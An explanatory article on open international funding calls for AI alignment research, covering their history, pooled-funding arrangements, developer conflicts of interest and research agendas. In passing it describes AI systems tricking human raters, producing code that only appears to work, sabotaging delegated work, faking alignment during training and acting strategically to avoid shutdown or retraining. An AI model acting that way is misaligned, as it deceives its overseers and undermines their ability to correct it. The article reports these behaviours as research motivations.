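# Open international calls for AI alignment research: how they are designed, how they select, and what they have produced

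## What an open call for alignment research is, and how such calls began

An open call for AI alignment research is a public invitation to propose work on making AI systems do what people intend. Anyone who meets the published conditions can enter, and the funder pays for the proposals it judges best. Such calls date from 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, opened one with money from Elon Musk. Governments, AI companies and philanthropic foundations have run at least a dozen since. The best documented is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened in July 2025.

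### What alignment research is

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also includes avoiding harmful side effects and maintaining human oversight and control. The institute's *Our priority research areas*, written for applicants to the Alignment Project, divides the field into two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

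Suppose a developer wants a model that writes working software. Checking every program properly would cost too much, so people rate the programs, and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater in a hurry gives the same rating to a program that works and one that only appears to work. If the second kind is easier to write, training will favour it. The resulting model is misaligned because it earns high ratings for plausible software but does badly at writing software that works.

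Better raters would help only for a while. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI gave the example of a model that generates a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human could reliably judge safe or dangerous to run. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, offered to fund research on failures such as the tricking of human raters, including how often it happens in practice and how much harm it does. Open Philanthropy worried more that AI systems might come to pursue goals that no one gave them. It thought the reasons to expect this were plausible but not conclusive, and pointed out that AI systems already sometimes act strategically to avoid shutdown or retraining.

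### Why funders pay outsiders

AI companies employ their own alignment researchers, but one reason to pay university departments to do the same work is independence. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, argued that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The UK government published her statement in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that no single lab could make large populations of interacting AI systems safe, and that a diverse research community keeps safety standards transparent.

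Another reason for open calls is that the field is short of people. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described alignment as "urgent and under-resourced" in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). OpenAI told applicants that they needed no experience in alignment and that it was actively looking for newcomers. A call can also pay for part of the time of people who would probably never join a company's alignment team. Two of the Alignment Project's grantees, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are economists who study how rules and information shape incentives. AISI describes their project as applying that theory to AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.

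Outside researchers are at a disadvantage because experiments on large models need more computing power than most universities can afford. Several funders therefore offer computing as well as cash. The Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government.

Funders gave these reasons when announcing their own programmes, and a company that praises independent research also gains reputation and ideas from it. The argument about numbers seems stronger than the one about independence, because it assumes only that useful people work elsewhere, whereas independence depends on who funds the research and on what terms.

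### The open call and its alternatives

Instead of running an open call, a funder could support alignment research in three other ways. It could offer grants to researchers it already knows. It could pay for a person's time and training through a fellowship and leave the project details for later. Or it could hire staff to do the work in-house, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does with more than 100 technical staff, according to its *The Alignment Project*.

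The same grantmakers often work in more than one of these ways. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes what junior staff on Coefficient Giving's technical team would do. Their "active grantmaking" would include pitching neglected work to potential grantees and helping to found new organisations. Their "passive grantmaking" would involve processing incoming proposals and drafting sections of future calls. Each section usually takes a long literature review and many conversations with outside experts.

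In an open call, applicants find the funder, whereas a funder that invites grants has to search for people itself and can find only those within reach of its own contacts. Open calls require the funder to read many proposals, and applicants spend many hours on proposals that are not funded. In 2018, researchers asked the Future of Life Institute for $47 million and it awarded $2 million, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). But the funder also learns who wants to do this work and what it would cost. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to gauge demand, and urged people to apply even if they were unsure that they would accept a grant.

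A single call can combine these forms. OpenAI's open call included a one-year, $150,000 fellowship for graduate students, with half the money for a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

### The parts of a call

A call begins when one or more funders commit money, before anyone applies. The funder then chooses topics and publishes them in a request for proposals (RFP), the document that opens the call. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in 2025, with a star on those it most wanted and a dagger on those where it would hold proposals to a high standard. The funder also sets rules on who can apply. The Challenge Fund, a smaller programme on AI security that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in March 2025, accepted academic institutions and non-profits in the UK and abroad, according to AISI's *Grants*.

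Judging commonly has two stages. Applicants first send a short expression of interest (EOI), and the funder invites only a shortlist of them to write a full proposal. Open Philanthropy asked for EOIs of 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. For the first round of the Alignment Project, *How to apply*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a deadline of 10 September 2025 and a date for first-stage results only a week later, on 17 September. AISI also gives each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor, one of its own experts, who helps to improve the proposal before the final assessment.

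The funder then makes the awards and monitors the projects, which eventually produce results. Under the Challenge Fund's terms, for example, the funder and grantee hold a kick-off meeting within two weeks of signing a grant agreement. The UK AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Grantees also attend regular progress meetings. For a small non-profit with no reserves, payment in arrears could matter as much as the size of the grant. The results are mostly papers, software and newly trained researchers, and they tend to arrive long after the awards are announced.

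### From 2015 to 2026

The first call grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* reports that Musk then announced a $10 million donation, and the institute issued a request for proposals to give out $6 million of it. According to Communications of the ACM, the institute would consider proposals in law, economics and ethics as well as computer science, but only for work on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. In July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) named 37 teams that would share about $7 million over three years, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes the scheme as the first of its kind. Sources therefore give three figures for this call, $6 million planned, about $7 million awarded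 and $11 million in a headline, so comparisons with other calls need to use the same kind of figure.

The 2018 round drew on the same Musk donation, but the Future of Life Institute (2018) narrowed the round's scope to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* gives an aim close to today's definition of alignment: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

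Larger institutions began running calls in 2023. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $10.9 million through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, another philanthropic funder. OpenAI opened its Superalignment Fast Grants in December with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Late that year, four AI developers and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now manages the fund, recounts its history in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

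The calls of 2025 came close together. In February, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy Eric Schmidt co-founded, announced the first projects of its new AI Safety Science programme (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). Open Philanthropy's RFP was open until April. AISI followed with the Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme according to DIGIT, and then the Alignment Project.

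| Year | Funder and call | Announced sum | Form of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, first round | about $7M awarded | Project and centre grants, most planned at $100,000–$500,000 |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute, second round | $2M awarded | Grants to academic and other non-profit researchers |
| 2023 | NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9M awarded | Grants to 11 projects, all at US institutions |
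| 2023 | OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | $10M | Grants of $100,000–$2M; fellowships of $150,000 |
| 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | over $10M | Grants through several calls on narrow topics |
| 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | $10M | Grants to 27 projects |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy, technical safety RFP | about $40M planned | Grants of $50,000–$5M, from computing costs to new organisations |
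| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £5M | Grants of £50,000–£200,000 |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | over £15M at launch; £27M by February 2026 | Grants of £50,000–£1M; computing credits; venture capital |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | sums per project only | Grants of up to $1M, or of $1M–$5M and above |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind and four partners, multi-agent safety | up to $10M | Research grants, open worldwide |
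| 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab, Safety Research Grants | up to $50,000 per project | Credits for the company's model-training service |

Some of this money went to related subjects. NSF's 11 projects include one on power systems and one on testing self-driving vehicle software, and the grants the Frontier Model Forum announced include several on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. According to the project's website, however, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to run other academic grants.

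Other funders opened calls in the meantime, on narrower subjects. In June 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners invited proposals on what happens when AI agents from different organisations interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says this work is needed because making each model safe on its own is no longer enough once different actors' agents share digital infrastructure. In August Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, open until 31 October 2026, combines grants with office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin. It gives priority to people who will work there in person, so it is less open than most calls.

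### How much money this is

The five calls from 2015 to 2023 totalled roughly $40 million, even counting projects on related subjects. Open Philanthropy planned to spend the same amount in five months of 2025.

Estimates of that funder's total spending are harder to compare. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million in 2024. (Transformer, a news publication on AI, disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.) For 2025, MATS puts the technical AI safety team's grants at more than $150 million. The more than twelvefold difference almost certainly overstates the growth, because Transformer's figure is an outside estimate for one class of project, while the MATS figure comes from an advertisement for a place on the team and covers all of the team's grants in a broader field. Spending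 very probably rose a lot, since the 2025 RFP alone had a planned budget more than three times Transformer's figure for 2024.

If Open Philanthropy spent only the $40 million it had planned for the RFP, the call accounted for about a quarter of the $150 million the team granted that year. The rest went to researchers through other calls or by invitation. The RFP's share may have been higher, because Open Philanthropy had said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

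The Alignment Project launched with about $20 million, more than Transformer's estimate of Open Philanthropy's total alignment funding in 2024. As Transformer pointed out, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency had already committed £59 million, nearly four times as much, to another British programme, Safeguarded AI. The agency is a government funder of high-risk research and also a partner in the Alignment Project.

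## How several funders pay for one call

Sixteen organisations back the Alignment Project. Funders that share a call have to decide whose money pays for which proposal. European governments have tried most of the possible arrangements, because they wanted their researchers to collaborate across borders but also wanted to keep control of their budgets. *Joint programming in European science and technology policy* (Hünermund and Licht, 2016) reports that 87% of Europe's public spending on research and development remained at the national level in 2014.

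### Common, virtual and mixed pots

In a common pot, the funders pay into a single budget, and a central office uses it to fund the best proposals wherever they come from. According to ERA-LEARN's *Real Common pot*, a guide for European research agencies, each national agency has to accept the decisions of a joint body and may end up paying researchers who are neither citizens nor residents of its country.

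A country may also pay in more than its researchers win back. The debate over these transfers is called *juste retour*, French for "fair return". Hünermund and Licht add that a government might cut its own spending and rely on its partners, and that a shared budget can require changes in national law.

In a virtual pot, the funders judge all the proposals together and agree on one ranking, but each pays only its own country's applicants. Hünermund and Licht cite a 2012 count in which about 80% of European joint programmes worked this way. The Belmont Forum, a partnership of agencies that supports research on environmental change, does the same on a wider scale. If a team has members from the United States, South Africa and Japan, institutions in each country pay their own member.

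A mixed pot combines the two. Part of the money goes to the best proposals from anywhere, and each country keeps the rest for its own applicants.

Suppose countries A and B can each fund two grants, and every proposal comes from a single country and needs one grant. A joint panel ranks five proposals. Researchers in A wrote the top four, and researchers in B wrote the fifth.

| Rank | Country | Common pot | Virtual pot | Mixed pot, half of the money shared |
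|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | A | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 3 | A | Funded | No grant | Funded |
| 4 | A | Funded | No grant | No grant |
| 5 | B | No grant | Funded | Funded |

The common pot pays for the top four proposals, so B's whole contribution goes to researchers in A. In the virtual pot, A can pay for only the first two. B will not pay for the third and fourth because they come from A. It pays for the fifth and cannot use the rest of its money, which is a quarter of the total budget. The weakest proposal therefore gets a grant while two better ones do not.

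In the mixed pot, each country contributes enough for one grant to the shared part, which funds the top two proposals. A's remaining money funds the third proposal and B's funds the fifth. Only the fourth proposal loses out to a weaker one, and half of B's money stays in B.

The gaps get worse when teams span several countries, as European programmes usually require. In an example from Hünermund and Licht, four countries can each pay for two grants. The best team has two members from country B and one from A, so funding it uses up B's budget. The second-best team, from B and C, then gets nothing, although C has not spent anything.

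ERA-LEARN (2015) lists several ways agencies have limited the damage in past calls, such as inviting only as many full proposals as would cost 2 to 3.5 times each national budget, or raising a country's budget once the first applications are in. The European Union also contributes up to a third of the spending in some joint calls. Two-thirds of the networks that answered ERA-LEARN's questions put some of this money into a "balancing" pot to fill such gaps. Using all of it for gaps usually funds the most projects, according to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls*, but then no country can count on a fixed share.

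Research on the Eurostars programme gives an estimate of what a virtual pot costs. Between 2008 and 2013, the programme had €472 million for small and medium-sized firms that do research in 33 countries. Some countries ran out of money earlier than others, so some firms missed out for reasons unrelated to the quality of their projects. Hünermund and Czarnitzki compared these firms with funded firms next to them in the ranking. Hünermund and Licht report that grants to higher-ranked projects created more jobs, and that each job created cost 27% more than it would have under a common pot. In a simulation, spending the European Commission's quarter of the budget as a common pot would have avoided a large part of the extra cost.

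The 27% figure should not be applied to alignment research, which has no measure of success as simple as a count of jobs. Even the direction of the effect depends on whether the judges can tell in advance which proposals are better. Funding the fifth-ranked proposal instead of the third wastes money if they can, but loses very little if their ranking is close to chance.

### The Alignment Project's backers

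The Alignment Project's backers include companies, philanthropies and investment funds as well as public bodies. The public backers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The Canadian institute works through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that is also a backer itself. The four companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The philanthropies and investment funds are Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

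AISI's website lists all the backers but not how much each one gives. Other announcements include figures for a few of them.

| Backer | Known contribution | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6M ($7.5M) | None announced; Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Up to $1M (Canadian) | Canadian research only |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5M | Cloud computing credits instead of cash |
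| Private investors | No total announced | Equity in the companies they fund |
| All other backers | No separate figures announced | Each may set its own |

The UK AI Security Institute announced £12 million of additional funding when six new partners joined in February 2026, but did not say who is providing about £6.4 million of it. OpenAI is providing the rest. The Canadian contribution is the only part of the roughly £15 million in launch funding with a published figure. More than three-quarters of the £27 million total therefore cannot be attributed to a specific funder.

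The Canadian money is the clearest case of a virtual pot. Davidson (2025) wrote for CIFAR, in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, that the $1 million was specifically for research in Canada. The pledge is in Canadian dollars and worth roughly £500,000, since BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* valued the whole fund at $29 million when it stood at £15 million.

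CIFAR chose four projects, two at the University of Toronto and two at the University of Alberta. One of them, led by the statistician Bei Jiang, will try to estimate language model failures that are too rare to observe in ordinary testing. Each project gets $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs $660,000, and extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million, more than the original pledge. CIFAR also counts the four among the sixteen projects of its own safety programme, so adding the two programmes together would count them twice.

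Reserving money for one country changes who wins only if at least one of that country's winning proposals would otherwise have lost to a better one from elsewhere. If the four Canadian proposals would have won anyway, CIFAR's money freed other funders' money for applicants in other countries, and the result was the same as in a common pot. AISI's announcement does not rank the winners, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reservation changed the result.

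OpenAI's money looks much more like a contribution to a shared fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the grant increases the number of already vetted projects the current round can pay for, and describes the portfolio as worldwide. In the example above, the money moves the cut-off further down the list.

The Alignment Project is a mixed pot overall, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not call it one. Everyone applies through the same government portal, and a common panel assesses the full proposals. But AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and AISI warns applicants that other funders may issue grant agreements with different terms. The recommended project length also depended on the funder. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025)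 advised 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general.

The European schemes set money aside by country, but here funding also depends on the type of applicant. Universities and non-profits typically receive grants, while a company may instead receive an investment in exchange for equity. A start-up with a useful idea but no obvious way to make money from it could therefore impress the panel and still fail to find an investor. AISI told applicants that the investments would follow a standard venture capital model but did not give their size. A forum post, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, gave a range of $100,000 to $2 million. The post is a doubtful source because it also lists Google DeepMind as a collaborator, which the official lists of backers do not.

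This looser arrangement makes it easy for funders to join. In virtual and mixed pots, each funder usually pays and monitors its own grantees, according to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*. CIFAR could take part without sending Canadian public money abroad, and investors could do so without giving money away. A strict common pot would probably have had fewer members and less money, so it might have funded fewer good projects even if it had spent that money better.

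### What the £27 million includes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described the same £27 million in two ways. In February 2026 it called the sum the "total funding available for alignment research", and the UK government likewise announced that the money was now available. According to the project's website now, over £27 million "were awarded" to more than 60 projects in the first round. Both descriptions could be correct if the first round used all the money, but in February AISI still expected to open a second round that summer, which would also have needed funding.

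Dividing £27 million by 60 projects gives £450,000 each, which is best treated as a rough upper limit on the average cash grant. The average would be lower if AISI had kept some of the money back or spent some on administration, or if the total included Amazon's computing credits. Davidson listed the credits as an addition to the original £15 million, but the later announcements do not say whether the £27 million includes them. Subtracting the full £5 million in credits would reduce the average to about £370,000.

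The average of £450,000 also doesn't show what a typical grantee received, so a researcher who budgeted around it could be far too high or too low. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million total could, for example, have been made up of twenty grants of £1 million and forty of £175,000. The Canadian projects each received about £85,000 for their first year, less than a fifth of the average.

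### When AI developers pay for research on their own products

OpenAI provides about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic has backed the project since its launch. Both companies build the kind of model that the grantees will study, and both could gain or lose from the findings.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examines industry ties in research on language technology and uses Davis and Stark's definition of a conflict of interest. Under that definition, a person has a conflict if someone else relies on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable, whether or not they act on the interest. A researcher who hopes for another grant from a developer therefore has a conflict when judging that developer's models, even if the work turns out to be honest.

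Critics of the technology industry's role in universities often compare it with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, asked readers to imagine a health policy conference where tobacco companies had paid most of the costs and funded many of the speakers. They argued that most people would find this inconceivable today, yet academics who study AI ethics accept something similar from large technology companies. Drawing on their figures, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for such companies or taken money from them.

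*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) points out that a company can shape a field's agenda just by paying academics to work on the directions it prefers. The critics therefore do not need to show that anyone falsifies results. Researchers may not notice this influence. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) warns that many effects of a conflict of interest are subconscious, and that people find reasons for their choices afterwards.

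In alignment, the most likely problem with funding from developers is that some research gets neglected. A developer benefits from research that makes its models follow instructions more reliably. It benefits much less from evidence that a model is too dangerous to release, or that a whole training method cannot be made safe. A field that depended on developers' money could do too little of the research that produces such evidence, even if every result it published were honest.

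The comparison with tobacco is weaker here than in other fields, though. Cigarette makers had nothing to gain from proof that smoking causes cancer, whereas a developer whose models misbehave will lose customers and so has good reason to want a remedy. Some evidence also suggests that industry money helps researchers. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, in which academics with industry funding published more and could examine more novel and interesting topics. But companies may choose to fund people who already publish a lot, and we can't tell from a count of papers which questions went unstudied.

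OpenAI maintains that its grant does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". Applications closed in September 2025, and when OpenAI announced its grant the following February, it described a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI influenced the topics of the call. It could in principle still have had a say in which of the vetted proposals to fund, and its assurance is the only public evidence that it did not. Anthropic was a backer before anyone applied, so the argument from timing does not apply to it.

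The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of judging. It also kept the experts who help applicants off the final panel, to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". That exclusion should stop experts from favouring proposals they helped to write, but it doesn't stop a funder from favouring its own interests. The rule that lets each funder score applications by its own criteria makes no exception for funders that are AI developers.

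The advisory board raises a similar question. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, sits on the board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. Another member, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The board guides the project's direction and research focus. That role does not necessarily include choosing grantees, but AISI's guidance to applicants does not cover what members must do when their own organisation applies.

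Funders could also influence whether results are published. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and its funding source, and that projects with venture capital might involve commercially sensitive information. A rule that no funder can delay or veto a paper would protect independence better than an assurance about how projects are selected, because it would still apply after a project had produced findings that embarrassed a funder.

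The AISI staff who run the programme are not fully independent of AI developers either. The institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and it needs developers' goodwill to keep that access. But it is a government body with its own budget, and most of the £27 million would remain if OpenAI withdrew.

*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* accepts industry money if it comes with full protection for academic freedom, but proposes strict limits on it. Universities would stop counting industry grants as a sign of good performance, and industry-funded research would in effect pay a heavy tax. The paper would also prohibit "match" funding, in which public money supplements a company's contribution. The Alignment Project comes fairly close to match funding because it puts public and company money into the same call, although no one has suggested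 that the public share depends on what the companies give.

The AI Safety Fund depends more heavily on developers. Its money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic partners that include Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The Frontier Model Forum has not published the size of each contribution. It lists "independent, standardized evaluations" of AI models among the fund's aims. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first and kept the companies at a distance. The Forum, whose founding members are the same four developers, took over when Meridian began to close in 2025.

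The fund has nevertheless paid for work that could embarrass its backers. Its latest 11 grants, chosen from more than 100 proposals, include one to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, and one to SecureBio to test whether agents can do tasks that would enable large-scale harm. These grants are evidence against the critics' simplest claim, that developers pay only for flattering research. They do not show whether the Forum would support a project that threatened a member's next product, and its members now control the organisation that decides which projects to fund.

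A common pot normally protects grantees from any single contributor, because no contributor can choose which projects its money supports. That protection is much weaker when the contributors' association runs the pot. Developers provide a smaller share of the Alignment Project's money and do not run it, but its rules let each of them score the proposals.

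## How a call decides which research to ask for

No one knows which approach to alignment will work, or whether any current one will, so a funder opening a call has to decide how much its own views should narrow the request. If it asks for anything useful, it may get proposals too different to compare easily, but if it names a single technique, it may spend all its money on one that doesn't work. Four calls took very different positions on this.

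| Call | What applicants learn from it | What the funder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Two broad questions, with problems sorted by academic discipline | Projects that build on one another |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 topics, with marks for favourites and for topics with a high bar | Good ideas in areas its staff do not know |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | Three main directions and a few other topics | Detailed guidance for newcomers |
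| Safeguarded AI | One plan whose parts depend on one another | Protection if the plan turns out to be wrong |

### Two questions for many disciplines

The Alignment Project's two questions are how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them. These are too broad for most researchers to start from, so the UK AI Security Institute broke them into problems for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. It advised applicants to go straight to their own field and also welcomed proposals on problems it had not listed.

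Economics is a good example. Employers often pay workers a share of what they produce without knowing everything the workers could do. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll showed that, under certain assumptions, paying a fixed share gives such an employer the highest guaranteed profit.

Suppose the employer knows only that the worker can produce £100 of output at a personal cost of £10. With a half share, the worker gets £50, or £40 after the cost. The worker will choose another action only if it also leaves them at least £40 on average, so their half of the output must average at least £40. The employer gets an equal half, so the employer also averages at least £40, whatever the worker does.

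UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that this result assumes no action can severely harm the employer. Suppose the worker also has an option that takes no effort and produces £100 nine times in ten, but causes a loss of £10,000 one time in ten. If the worker does not share in losses, this option is worth £45 to them on average, so they prefer it, and the employer loses £955 on average.

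In the alignment version, the employer is a person who delegates work to an AI system, which may have abilities that nobody anticipated. Sabotage is one of the actions that alignment researchers most need to consider. UK AISI therefore asks economists to find the best arrangement when reducing the probability of harm also makes the model less useful.

Some of the economics also has to change, because economists usually treat a person's goals as fixed, while developers can alter a model's goals through training. A model that detects it is in training might act strategically to avoid being altered. UK AISI asks how this would affect debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner.

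For learning theorists, the problem is that infinitely many functions can fit a model's training data and still give different answers on new inputs. A model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, depending on which function it has learned. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks which features of training determine the function a model learns. It separates established problems from questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work, such as whether anyone can prove an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. At the empirical end of the list, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for tests of AI performance on tasks that people lack the time, money or expertise to judge.

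The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained this breadth in its notice to applicants by saying that progress will not come from one discipline alone. On the forum LessWrong, it added that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. One early reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

Even so, UK AISI acknowledged that many questions on the list concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight, meaning methods for judging work that people cannot judge unaided. It said the level of detail varied because of what its own teams and collaborators had worked on, and told applicants not to read this as a ranking. But in its own research agenda, the alignment team says it aims to "conduct and fund" theoretical work in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. A game theorist interested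 in debate could therefore find several ready-made questions with reading lists, while someone with an unrelated idea had to work out the connection alone.

The funder mainly gives up coherence among the projects it funds. An economist's theorem about contracts and a learning theorist's bound on forgetting might both be excellent without helping each other.

### Favourites and high bars

Open Philanthropy marked its preferences among the 21 research areas in its call. It starred eight favourites, put a dagger beside three for which it set a high bar, and left ten unmarked. It urged applicants who were considering several topics to avoid those with daggers and, ideally, to choose one with a star.

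The areas fall into five groups. The first, adversarial machine learning, has half of the stars. In this research, one team tries to make a model safe and another tries to break it. The group includes AI control, which means restraining and monitoring untrusted systems. The second group covers more sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training, and has two stars. The third group, on the inner workings of models, and the fourth, on predicting their behaviour from general principles, have one star each. The last group covers alternative approaches and has two areas, both marked with daggers.

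A separate guide, Open Philanthropy (2025), gives eligibility criteria and sample projects for individual research areas. One area is unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about virology, from a model. Researchers must test their method against an opponent with full access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Open Philanthropy suggested testing whether an opponent given some of the removed facts could recover the rest. Existing methods had failed such tests, so a proposal with a weaker test could have claimed success without achieving anything new.

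Criteria like these help applicants judge whether they have a chance and make results easier to compare. They also reflect forecasts. For research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, Open Philanthropy would fund only work on failures in which the model competently pursues a harmful goal. It excluded hallucinations and simple mistakes because it expected them to become rarer as developers made models more capable. A researcher who disagreed with that forecast and wanted to study those failures would have needed other funding.

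The daggers, which mark topics held to a high bar, are harder to defend. One is on "new moonshots", meaning entirely new research agendas for aligning systems far more intelligent than people. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working for such systems, and that fundamental research seemed necessary. It therefore set a high bar for the kind of idea that, by its own reasoning, the field seems to need. There may be a good reason for this, since anyone can claim to have a new paradigm and grantmakers have no track record or standard test for checking the claim. Even so, the decision leaves a gap that another funder could fill.

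Open Philanthropy said that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a list of the objectively most important topics. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given a similar warning about an earlier funding offer. In *AI alignment topics*, he said he expected a bias towards what he considered important, though he also expected to fund topics outside the usual research paradigms or people with unusual backgrounds. Evaluators can probably tell good work from bad more reliably in a field they know, but favouring familiar fields can leave whole areas unfunded because nobody on the staff happened to work in them.

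### OpenAI's short list

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants, it named three main directions: weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and scalable oversight. It asked whether researchers could use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to build a lie detector for AI. It also listed honesty, robustness to attack and a few other topics in a single line.

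Research on weak-to-strong generalisation addresses the problem that people will be weak supervisors of systems more capable than they are. Researchers can study this today by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. Suppose a small model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a large model trained on the correct answers scores 80%. The researchers then train the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. If the large model only copies those answers, it will score about 60%. A score of 75% would mean that it had recovered three-quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%, presumably because it had already learned much of what the task required. A method that did this reliably might let people train systems whose work they cannot check. However, the results might not apply to human supervisors, because a large model might imitate human errors more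 easily than a small model's errors.

A list this short is quick to write, and a newcomer can read it in a minute. It suited a call that promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. But it limits applicants to what one team finds interesting at the time. In a 2025 review of the field, Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI and no named successor to its Superalignment team, whose project included the grants. Interest in weak-to-strong generalisation has outlasted the team, and UK AISI still wants experimental and theoretical evidence on when this and other methods work.

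### Safeguarded AI: one plan with many parts

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British funder of high-risk research, went furthest in setting the research agenda itself, writing the plan first and then looking for teams to carry out each part. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes Safeguarded AI as an effort to build AI that can manage physical and digital systems with quantitative guarantees.

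To verify an AI controller for a power grid, for example, engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the added probability of a blackout. An AI then searches for a certificate, a mathematical object that proves that the controller meets the specification. A certificate can be extremely hard to find but is much easier to check, so people don't need to trust the AI that found it, as long as they trust the checker, the model of the grid and the specification.

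The original plan, from early 2024, also had a political aim. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" of this kind.

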